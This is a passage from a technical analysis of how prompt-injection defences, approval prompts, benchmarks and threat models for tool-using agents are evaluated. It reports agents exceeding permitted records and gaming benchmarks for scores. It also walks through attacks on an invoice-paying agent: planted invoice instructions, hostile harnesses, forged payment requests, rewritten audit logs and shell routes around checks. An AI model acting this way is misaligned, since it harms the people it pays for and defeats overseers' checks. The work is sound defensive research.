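The available studies of human approval are not encouraging. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The command was on the screen, so trusted rendering would not have helped most of these testers.

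Anthropic published the study to support replacing such prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But Anthropic also reports that real Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those are probably harmless, but people probably don't study each one.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better display helps. Their example is close to the accounts agent. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a planted instruction leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both correct, and the approval can bind them exactly, yet the action breaks the user's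 restriction. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
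| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer bad requests when the display gave more information, but even with the best display they approved almost a quarter of them. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement worked better than the plain log. After adjustment, the rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study also assumes that the adversary cannot tamper with the program that records the earlier steps. A hostile harness that kept this record could leave out the step that copied the raw rows.

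These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because half of what they saw was harmful. An employee who has approved 200 honest invoices is in a position more like the testers'.

Approvals of software commands have a related gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80, the action had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. An approval would have to cover the script's contents as well as its name to specify exactly what runs.

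An automated approver doesn't get tired, and it can also use trusted rendering. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that reviews actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. The reviewer still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it misclassified something the user had said as permission. Its independence depends on where it runs. A hostile harness can skip a reviewer it is supposed to call, and Fu and colleagues showed that a hostile router can sit between an agent and its reviewer.

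Agents can ask people for approval less often, but this has drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that production systems reduce approval fatigue in ways that either widen what the agent may do without asking or depend on a correctly configured sandbox. The payment regulation allows a similar tradeoff. A bank must authenticate the payer when they create or change a list of trusted payees, but may skip this for payments to anyone already on the list. An accounts department could likewise have someone examine each new supplier account carefully on a separate device. An inflated invoice from a listed supplier could then go through without anyone being asked to approve it.

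## Testing a guarantee against the adversary it names

A vendor might tell the company that its accounts agent never pays an account that isn't on the supplier list, even if an adversary takes over the harness, and offer as proof a score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo. Nobody attacks the harness in that benchmark, so even an accurate score is not evidence for the claim about a hostile harness.

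### Matching tests to placements

A reviewer can find this kind of mismatch by going through the adversary's components one at a time:

1. List the components in A, the set that the threat model lets the adversary control at the start.
2. For each one, look for a test in which the attacker could put anything there. It helps to ask who wrote the component's contents during the test, the attacker or the researchers.
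3. Check that the test used the same defence in the same kind of agent.
4. Check that the attack worked with the defence switched off.
5. Mark any component without such a test as untested. The guarantee may still hold there, but only a proof or an argument about the design supports it.

A defence that works on one agent doesn't always work on another, which is the reason for step 3. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands, and tested each on 200 attack-task pairs with five models. Neither adaptation measurably improved security. The finding covers only those adaptations, but a buyer who relied on the originals' published scores would have been misled.

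Benchmarks differ in where they place the adversary. ASB and MCPTox include malicious tools, but AgentDojo does not, according to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026). *HarnessSafe* (2026) covers stored state with 328 cases on seven harnesses, and records how far each planted risk gets, from entering the harness to being cleaned up.

A benchmark may give its attacker less control than the attacker's label implies. Bai and colleagues let the attacker supply extensions, but any harm had to result from the agent's own processing. A passing result is therefore no evidence about extensions that run their own code inside the harness process.

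### What AgentDojo exercises

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from simulated applications, user tasks and attacker goals. Some of the applications' data, such as the body of an email, contains placeholders for the attacker's text, which reaches the model when a tool returns that data. In the banking setting, a user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

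The researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. For office work, Slack, travel and banking, in that order, this gives:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated application to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether the money was transferred. The benchmark does not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

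The attacker controls text in tool results, which is the content placement. The benchmark's code builds the context, runs the tools and keeps the state, and the attacker never controls that code. No case lets the attacker edit a settings file, reuse an approval or call the payment tool without going through the model.

An agent with no payment check can still score zero if its model ignores every planted instruction. GPT-5.4 did so on a subset of AgentDojo. GPT-5.5, also undefended, scored zero on the 949 cases of MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for multi-agent systems, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) warns that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. If a harness that enforces nothing can get the same score as a secure one, the score is no evidence about a hostile harness.

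A benchmark result can also be weak evidence about how well an agent resists hostile content. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attacks from a selection of existing cases succeeded against a recent model, with any of the defences tested or with none, so those cases could not show whether a defence helped. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected fixed attacks to be inadequate, and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defence.

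### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers proposed some text, observed how the defended system responded, kept the most promising attempts and tried again. Three versions of this loop were automated, using gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, and the fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

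| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats the trusted text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| Adds an optimised prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
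| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one in its original setup. On a subset of scenarios that both the automated search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

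Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection, so their tests place the adversary in the content the agent reads. RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. For the accounts agent, the attacker would be the employee, who is trusted in most of that agent's threat models.

Some of these attackers could see a detector's confidence score or a model's internal values. This information helps an attacker choose better words, but it didn't give these attackers control over any other component. An adaptive test is much stronger evidence than a fixed one about the adversary placement it tests, but it is no evidence about other placements.

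All 12 defences also depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text. Systems such as CaMeL and Progent enforce rules outside the agent's model, and most of their reported results come from fixed attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent against an adaptive attack. The attacker knows how the defence works and writes content the agent reads, but cannot change the model's weights or the enforcement code. The attacker is again in the content placement, and the harness is trusted.

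The agent used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired with every attacker goal. Progent has a model that revises the policy as the agent reads tool results, and the adaptive attack tried to make that model permit the attacker's action. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the attack success rates:

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
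|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was less effective overall than the standard one, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues think that the wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to act. They did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, such as an invoice with an inflated amount. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The study is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, and the company behind it builds similar tools.

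The zeros for office work show why step 4 of the procedure matters. Attacks there failed even without Progent, so their failure with Progent is no evidence about whether Progent works. In the run that the researchers traced, the agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Even when asked directly, the agent could achieve only three of the six attacker goals.

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used the same 80 scenarios as Nasr and colleagues. A ready-made attack succeeded in two of them, and an attack that optimised its text over at most 25 queries succeeded in six. Attacks also succeeded more often as the attacking model got stronger.

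### The arithmetic of zero successes

When no attack succeeds, statistics can still put an upper limit on the success rate, given two assumptions: the cases are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and they succeed or fail independently. If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%:

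(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Successes | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 13.7% |
| 0 of 629 | 0.58% |
| 0 of 2,000 | 0.18% |

*SecureClaw* reports zero successful attacks on ASB, with an upper bound of 0.18% on the attack success rate. Even at that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 invoices has about an 84% chance of getting at least one through.

Benchmarks rarely satisfy the assumptions. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 27 attacker goals, and a model that refuses a goal in one task may well refuse it in the others. At the extreme, all cases with the same goal have the same outcome, so the benchmark amounts to 27 independent cases and the bound rises from 0.58% to 12.8%. Rerunning the same cases doesn't add independent ones. Real attackers also don't pick at random from a benchmark, so even a correct bound on the average rate is weak evidence about the worst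 invoice someone could write.

The 13.7% figure has no useful meaning for a suite of 25 hand-written bypass attempts, such as SecureClaw's, because the developers chose the attempts instead of drawing them at random from all possible bypasses. Adding 100 slight variations on a replayed approval could lower the calculated bound to 2.9% without testing anything new.

Such a suite is still useful because it shows that the running code refuses each manipulation it tests, which a proof about the design cannot show. If the suite also includes legitimate requests that go through, it rules out a checker that refuses everything. A reviewer can judge the suite by its coverage, looking for a case that attacks each premise of the guarantee. For example, if the guarantee requires the record of used approvals to survive a crash, some case should crash the executor just after a payment and then present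 the approval again.

One successful attack is enough to refute the guarantee, but it remains unproven however many attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Who records the evidence

The adversary may be able to influence the record of whether the attack succeeded. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a benchmark as a system under attack, because agents have already exploited weaknesses in benchmarks to get near-perfect scores without doing the tasks.

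AgentTriage (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates incidents using a log of events. Hooks, small pieces of code placed where an agent calls its tools, report each call and each result. Ordinary code then matches calls to results, compares them with a policy fixed before the run and attaches the supporting events to every conclusion. AgentTriage distinguishes a payment the agent attempted from one that went through. If a required event is missing, it reports that the evidence is insufficient.

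The diagnosis uses no language model, so anyone with the same log, software version and policy gets the same answer. The study includes 159 recorded runs on five agent frameworks (called runtimes in the paper). AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis right in 85.8% of 120 cases with a human verdict for comparison.

Ying and colleagues trust the hooks to record events accurately, and acknowledge that the system cannot show events outside them. If the accounts agent paid someone through a shell command that no hook covered, the diagnosis would match the log but miss the payment. A hostile harness could leave the payment out of the log, and every investigator who repeated the analysis would reach the same false conclusion. AgentTriage therefore provides useful evidence when the harness is trusted, as its threat model assumes.

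A test that examines only the agent's final answer can miss what the agent did to reach it. An agent might give an auditor the right total after opening payroll files it wasn't allowed to read. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HarnessAudit, which checks the whole run. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests in eight areas, including finance, and each specifies which tools and records the agent may use. The tasks use simulated services.

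The framework logs tool calls, access to records, messages between agents and state changes. It loads the scoring rules only after the run ends, so the agents can't see them. It then scores whether the agents stayed within their permissions, took valid steps towards the goal, and coped with planted instructions, ambiguous requests and tool errors. Ordinary code checks the permissions, and GPT-5.4 judges the more open-ended questions.

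The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness. These four, scored from 0 to 1, show the pattern:

| Model and harness | Task completion | Keeping to permitted records | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

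Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ranked first of the ten on completed work but was among the worse ones at keeping to permitted records. (The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its table lists 0.41, which agrees with its scoring formula.) Scores for coping with planted instructions ranged from 0.17 to 0.24. Multi-agent systems broke more rules than single agents, scoring 0.63 on keeping to permitted records, compared with 0.85 for single agents.

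Most of these violations did not require an adversary. The planted instructions test an adversary placed in the content. The hidden rules and separate logs keep the agents from influencing their own evaluation, but nobody replaced the harness's code in these tests.

If the harness is hostile, the record has to come from outside R(A), preferably from where the effect happens. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) uses the final state of the test environment and the operating system's record of processes and network connections, and counts an attack only if the intended effect occurred. An ordinary harness process cannot reach that record, but an adversary who controls the host can.

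Checking for an attack's effects also catches attacks that bypass a defence. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tested nine security mechanisms on six coding harnesses and used separate code to detect the attacks' effects. Some effects still occurred through routes the mechanism did not cover. A test that recorded only the mechanism's refusals would have counted those attacks as blocked.

### Seven tests for the accounts agent

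For the accounts agent, the bank's record is the one to trust. The tests below use the design in which a gateway on another machine holds the supplier list, the payment check and the banking credential. The gateway is connected to a test version of the bank. The guarantee is that no payment goes to an account that isn't on the supplier list. Each test should include the legitimate $4,200 invoice, which has to go through, and a run with the payment check switched off, in which the attack has to succeed.

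| Placement | Test | Result that would refute the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Content | People who know the policy write invoices, see what happens and try again | the bank receives a payment to an account that appears only in an invoice |
| Extension | Testers install a currency converter whose code searches for the credential, the supplier list and a route to the bank | the converter adds an account to the list and gets it paid, or pays one itself |
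| Stored state | Testers plant false bank details in the agent's memory and restore old copies of its files | the bank receives a payment to the planted account, or to a supplier the company has removed |
| Model connection | A proxy replaces the model's replies with payment requests | a forged request pays an unlisted account |
| Model | A script that knows every rule takes the model's place and tries long sequences of tool calls | some sequence of permitted calls ends in a payment to an unlisted account |
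| Harness process | A program with the harness's logins sends the gateway altered, repeated and malformed requests, and also tries the bank directly | the gateway pays an unlisted account, or the bank accepts such a payment without the gateway |
| Host | Testers get administrator rights on the agent's machine | they get an unlisted account paid by any route |

The tests of the model and the harness process don't need a language model, so they are easy to repeat after every change. *guardscope* (2026) similarly uses a mock harness that performs the same actions each time to calibrate its comparison of controls at a gateway, inside the harness and in the operating system's kernel.

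If the company instead keeps the check and the credential inside the harness, the guarantee fails against an adversary who controls the harness process or the host, so those two tests are unnecessary.

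## Stating the adversary's position in a threat model

A test result can mislead when the tester and the designer assume different adversaries. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on simulated file, finance and telecom tasks. When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time with CaMeL and 50.9% with no defence. That is a small reduction, but CaMeL's design trusts the user, so this attacker fell outside its threat model. The test was still worth running, since some companies have to worry about their own employees. But readers can tell whether a guarantee failed or never applied only if both threat models state who controls what.

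### Five threat models side by side

SafeHarness and EvoSafeHarness both put their defences inside the harness. SafeHarness has four fixed layers that filter inputs, evaluate tool calls, limit tool privileges and roll back after an attack. In EvoSafeHarness, Li and colleagues instead have a language model write a new harness for each combination of model and application, test it against attacks and revise it.

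*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes RAC, which checks each tool call against what the user authorised at the start and what the steps accepted so far support. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent only to find free meeting slots. RAC lets the agent read the calendar but stops it from then searching email and messaging a colleague, even though the agent has standing permission to use those tools.

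*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harness that turns each request into a contract listing the tools, data, effects and budget for that run. The paper uses "Scaffold" to mean the containers and machines on which the work runs. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents a software library that scores how far to trust each agent, checks its actions and logs them as evidence.

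| Paper | What the adversary controls | What is trusted | What is out of scope | Complete mediation | What fails if trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeHarness* | "any external channel", including user input, tool outputs, tool descriptions and conversation history | model weights and harness code, against direct changes | attackers who adapt to its detection patterns, and agents that write and run code, both left to later work | argued from the phases of the agent's loop, "leaving no unprotected stage" | explains what each layer adds, but not what a hostile harness would break |
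| Li and colleagues, EvoSafeHarness | outside content, or the user's request | weights, harness code, "trusted deployment policy" and the judges that score tests | no separate list | part of the definition: the harness "mediates every interaction" | not stated with the threat model |
| Liu and colleagues, contract architecture | skills, request text, outside content, and combinations of approved skills | the control plane (contract compiler, skill registry, policy evaluator, gates and attestation service) and the Scaffold's isolation | whether an authorised effect is harmful | a condition to measure | "A compromise of any of them defeats the boundary" |
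| Zhang and colleagues, RAC | prompts, retrieved content, tool outputs, and through them the model's proposals | the controller, and the permissions, tool descriptions and access decisions that the deployment supplies | actions that bypass the controller, hidden side effects, and permissions that are too broad | stated as an assumption | missing evidence leads to a refusal; no account of a hostile controller |
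| Quadri, KYA | eight kinds of threat, from prompt injection to a compromised operator | "a trusted operator" who holds the log's key, and a central collector | no separate list | checks "at every agent action" | treats a compromised collector separately |

Five papers are too few to show how common a fault is in the field, but they show how an imprecise phrase causes problems for someone who has to rely on it.

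### What "compromised" leaves open

SafeHarness issues a token for each tool at the start of a session. Each token expires after a set time and a set number of calls, which the paper says limits "the blast radius of a compromised agent session". This is true if "compromised" means that an invoice has misled the model, since a payment token good for one call permits only one bad payment. But if the adversary controls the harness process, the token limits nothing, because the harness both issues and checks the tokens. The paper's threat model makes clear that it means a misled model, but the sentence about tokens appears pages later, and many readers will see it without having read the threat model.

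Quadri describes an attack in which an adversary "compromises an exposed edge agent" and uses it to influence a second agent that shows no sign of trouble. KYA responds by counting a sub-agent's bad behaviour against the agent that called it. That works if the edge agent has only followed planted text. But KYA's core library runs in the agent's process, so an adversary who controls that process could stop the library from reporting the bad behaviour.

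Even papers that define the phrase disagree on its meaning. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use it to mean a misled model, while Kodathala and colleagues include the whole host machine. It is better to replace the word with the name of a component, as in "the adversary chooses the model's output" or "the adversary controls the harness process".

Zhang and colleagues come close to this. They list what their adversary can make the model propose, such as a call with a changed resource, a shifted purpose or a forged claim about which earlier step justifies it. A reader can take that list and check whether RAC relies on any of those items. (It doesn't. RAC rebuilds them from the controller's own records and keeps the model's explanations only for diagnosis.)

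### Code, settings and memory

A guarantee about the harness's code does not cover its settings, as the accounts agent's writable settings file showed. SafeHarness's rule-based check gives each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, for example 0.95 for deleting a database. It passes calls below a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. An adversary who could raise the lower threshold above 1 would get every call through this check without changing any code. Other thresholds determine when the remaining layers become stricter. The threat model doesn't place any of these settings inside or outside the boundary.

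The SafeHarness threat model handles memory better. It assumes the adversary can insert false entries into the conversation history, so the tests include that attack. In a harness that stores skills for reuse, the agent still behaved unsafely in about 56% of the memory-injection cases with SafeHarness switched on. If the threat model had assumed the history was safe, there would have been no reason to include that test.

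Li and colleagues treat the deployment policy and the code as trusted, but their threat model does not mention the state that their harnesses keep. One of their finance harnesses lets the agent sell an asset or pay an outside account, but not both, because the two actions together could drain the account. The harness must remember the first action to block the second, so an adversary who could erase that record could do both.

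Li and colleagues should also specify when their claim that the attacker cannot modify the harness code holds. A language model writes the code after reading records of earlier attacks. Those attacks came from benchmarks, so no live attacker influenced the code. But if a company repeated the search on its own traffic, people who email the company could put text into the records the model reads. A second model reviews each candidate harness and may catch some of these attempts to influence the code, but Li and colleagues designed that review to catch rules that fit the benchmark too closely.

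The other three papers also divide on this point:

- Zhang and colleagues state that they trust the controller to maintain the record of accepted steps, which covers RAC's most important state.
- Quadri counts an unreviewed change to an agent's model, tools or prompt as a threat, and compares a hash of the approved definition with the current one to detect it.
- Liu and colleagues include the skill registry and policy evaluator in their trusted computing base, but not the agent's memory, which they elsewhere place inside the harness.

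### Claims wider than the threat model

SafeHarness's abstract warns that "a single compromise at the harness level can cascade through the entire execution pipeline". The introduction's examples of such a compromise are poisoned tool outputs, altered tool descriptions and injected context, all of which reach the harness as input. Someone looking for protection against a hostile harness could easily mistake the warning for a description of what the design prevents. The abstract appropriately claims only to reduce the rate of successful attacks, which fell from 49.2% to 26.4% with one of the simpler harnesses.

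The mismatch in *KYA* is more serious because it affects a specific guarantee. Quadri's list of threats includes a compromised operator who alters old audit records, and his comparison table credits KYA with full coverage of audit tampering. But the assumptions on the same page include a trusted operator who holds the log's secret key.

KYA protects the log with a chain of HMACs, the keyed hashes that SecureClaw uses to bind approvals. Each record carries a tag that depends on the record, the key and the previous tag. Anyone who changes a record without the key breaks the chain from that point on, but someone with the key can delete the record of a $4,200 payment and recompute every later tag so that the chain still verifies.

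Quadri may be referring to two different people, such as an administrator who can edit the database and a colleague who keeps the key. If so, the guarantee is sound and only the wording is wrong, which "someone who can edit the log but does not hold the key" would correct.

Outside auditors face the same difficulty. The introduction presents KYA's evidence as something third parties can attest, then adds in brackets that only the operator can verify it in version 1. An HMAC uses the same key to make and check tags, so an auditor who could check the log could also forge it. Quadri mentions notarisation as a later upgrade. If the operator regularly deposited the latest tag with an outside party, a log rewritten afterwards would no longer match the deposit, even if whoever rewrote it held the key.

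Liu and colleagues write a more careful abstract. They built a small model of their data-access check and ran it on all 1,024 combinations of ten possible faults. It accepted the one faultless request and rejected the other 1,023. In the abstract, they call these conformance results and state that the results do not measure production safety.

Yet even this paper's threat model seems to claim more than its design guarantees. According to the threat model, text in a retrieved document cannot change which tools a run may use, because the harness settles that before it fetches the document. But in a later section, when a sub-agent needs a tool outside its contract, the harness draws up a new contract for a new sub-agent. A line planted in an invoice could therefore make the model request the payment tool. The new contract must pass the same fixed checks as the original, so stopping the payment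 would depend on those checks rather than on the harness having chosen the tools before it fetched the invoice.

### Routes around the check

Of 1,248 constructed workflows, 1,008 contained a step that RAC should block. RAC missed none of them, while the best simpler method missed 509. On workflows planned by a language model, RAC blocked 92.8% of the steps it should have, against 68.8% for the best simpler method. These figures cover only calls that reach the controller. Zhang and colleagues say the guarantee excludes actions that bypass it, such as a payment sent straight from the accounts agent's shell.

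Stopping here is often reasonable, because a library's developers cannot know which shells, credentials and network connections a customer will leave open. The fault is leaving the deployer with an assumption and no way to check it. This is worse when the assumption is hard to notice. Li and colleagues, for example, define a harness as something that mediates every interaction. A harness that misses some interactions fails the definition, but nothing prompts the reader to look for them. SafeHarness argues that its layers cover every phase of the loop, but that does not mean they cover every route to an effect. For instance, a program that the shell starts and leaves running can act after the loop has moved on.

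Liu and colleagues turn complete mediation into something a deployer can measure. The measurement starts from a list of events that does not come from the harness, because "Self-reported Harness traces cannot establish their own completeness". Then:

- N is the number of events on the independent list.
- O is the number that match a record in the monitor.
- X is the number of violations among those O events.
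- M = N − O is the number that the monitor missed.

The worst-case violation rate counts every missed event as a violation:

(X + M) / N

Suppose the bank's statement shows 1,000 payments from the accounts agent in a quarter, and the monitor has records of 990, all properly authorised. Based on the monitor's records alone, the violation rate is zero. The other ten payments still need to be explained, and in the worst case, where all ten are violations, the rate is (0 + 10) / 1,000, or 1%.

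Liu and colleagues require the upper confidence limit on this rate to stay below a ceiling chosen in advance. They also have testers deliberately open known bypasses to measure what share the monitor detects. They have not yet tried any of this on a running system. Their plan excludes any component whose calls nobody can count independently, so it would exclude a shell without an outside record, even though that may be the most likely way around the check.

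### Reading the assumptions as a list of attacks

Liu and colleagues introduce their threat model with the remark that "each assumption is a place the architecture can be attacked". It is good advice for readers as well as authors. They prove, for example, that every successful read of company data satisfied the policy at the moment it happened, given four premises. Applied to the accounts agent's supplier list, each premise suggests an attack:

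- The descriptions of sources and policies are authentic. An adversary could label last year's supplier list as the current one.
- Every read passes through the check. An adversary could have the agent read a list through the shell.
- Nothing relevant changes between the check and the read. The company could withdraw the agent's permission, or an adversary could swap the file, while an approved read waits in a queue.
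- The record of what the agent read comes from the bytes it actually received. A harness could log one list and use another.

The proof comes with a list of what it does not establish, including whether the descriptions are correct and whether the model's answer follows from the data. Stating premises this way makes it easier to find flaws in a threat model on paper, which is much better than discovering them later.

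Liu and colleagues also show that a vague label can be harmless if it is defined. They call skills "semi-trusted", a label similar to the "partially trusted" one that the HCP study rejected for in-process adapters. They mean that a skill's author is known to the harness, but the skill is not assumed to be correct or harmless, and the Scaffold's isolation is meant to contain it. They treat every failure in the control plane as total, so they do not go as far as SecureClaw's table of lost guarantees.

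### Who answers for which part

A threat model for a product also has to assign its assumptions to people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides the work among five groups:

| Group | What the brief expects of it |
|---|---|
| Model developers | anticipate how customers will use their models, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
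| Deployers | sandbox the agent, restrict its access, validate inputs and outputs, monitor its behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs |
| Tool and harness providers | supply tools and harnesses that others build into their systems |
| Third parties, such as merchants | may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | decide what to use the agent for, and grant and withdraw permissions |

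The brief's entry for harness providers describes them but gives them no security duty. This is odd, because the brief later calls the harness "a natural control point for monitoring, verification, logging, and enforcement". A deployer can restrict a harness from outside but usually cannot confirm that its permission check works, so the provider should have to state which files the check relies on and who may write to them.

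The brief recommends fixed controls "outside the agent's reasoning loop", a phrase with the same weakness as "compromised agent". A permission check in the harness's code is outside the model's reasoning, but an adversary who controls the harness can still remove it. The brief's claim that in CaMeL "the system always knows exactly where each piece of data originated" is true only while the adversary does not control the harness.

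The Frontier Model Forum is more guarded about the Model Context Protocol. Such standards can let users permit or restrict tools for each task, but the brief attributes the security of these controls to "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone". A company filling in the column for what enforces the guarantee therefore has to name the program that refuses the call, rather than write "uses MCP".

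Products also divide responsibility through their defaults. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and allows exemptions, so Anthropic is responsible for whether the sandbox works, and whoever configures the product is responsible for whether it is on and what it exempts. The makers of OpenCode left more responsibility to whoever configures it by excluding malicious MCP servers from their threat model.

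The brief suggests that guidance should address each group about the layers it directly controls. For a threat model, this means naming who is responsible for every component in T(G), because a component that nobody will take responsibility for is probably unprotected.

### The accounts agent, stated twice

The statement below fits on a page. In the trusted column, the permission check and the banking credential are in the harness. In the hostile column, the company has moved both, along with the supplier list, to a gateway on another machine.

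| | Trusted harness | Hostile harness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every payment goes to an account on the supplier list, is under $5,000 and belongs to a task that an employee started. The harness's log shows every payment. | Every payment goes to an account on the supplier list and is under $5,000. |
| The adversary starts with | text that the agent reads, such as an invoice | the harness process and everything it can read or write, including settings, memory and logins |
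| The adversary can reach | the context, the model's output and the confined shell | the same, plus any request the harness can send to the gateway |
| What must stay honest | the harness process, its settings and log, the supplier list, the credential, the operating system and the bank's interface | the gateway and its machine, the supplier list, the credential and the bank's interface |
| Routes to a payment | the harness's payment tool only; the shell can neither read the credential nor contact the bank | the gateway only; the bank accepts no other credential for this account |
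| How to check the routes | compare the bank's statement with the harness's log | compare the bank's statement with the gateway's log |
| Not covered | a wrong amount under $5,000, the wrong supplier on the list, a duplicate or missing payment, a false reply to the employee, or a leak of data in the context | all of these, plus payments that nobody asked for, a false harness log, and a leak of anything the harness can read |
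| If trust is misplaced | whoever can change the settings can pay any account the bank will pay | whoever controls the gateway can pay any account the bank will pay |
| Who answers for it | the harness's vendor for the check; the company for the settings, the list, file permissions and the shell | the gateway's developer for the check; the company for the gateway's machine, the list and the credential |
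| Review again after | a harness update, a new tool or extension, or a change in file permissions | a gateway update, a change in its policy, or a new credential for the account |

The hostile column has the weaker guarantee, although its design is stronger. If the company kept the check and the credential in the harness but assumed the hostile column's adversary, it could guarantee nothing.
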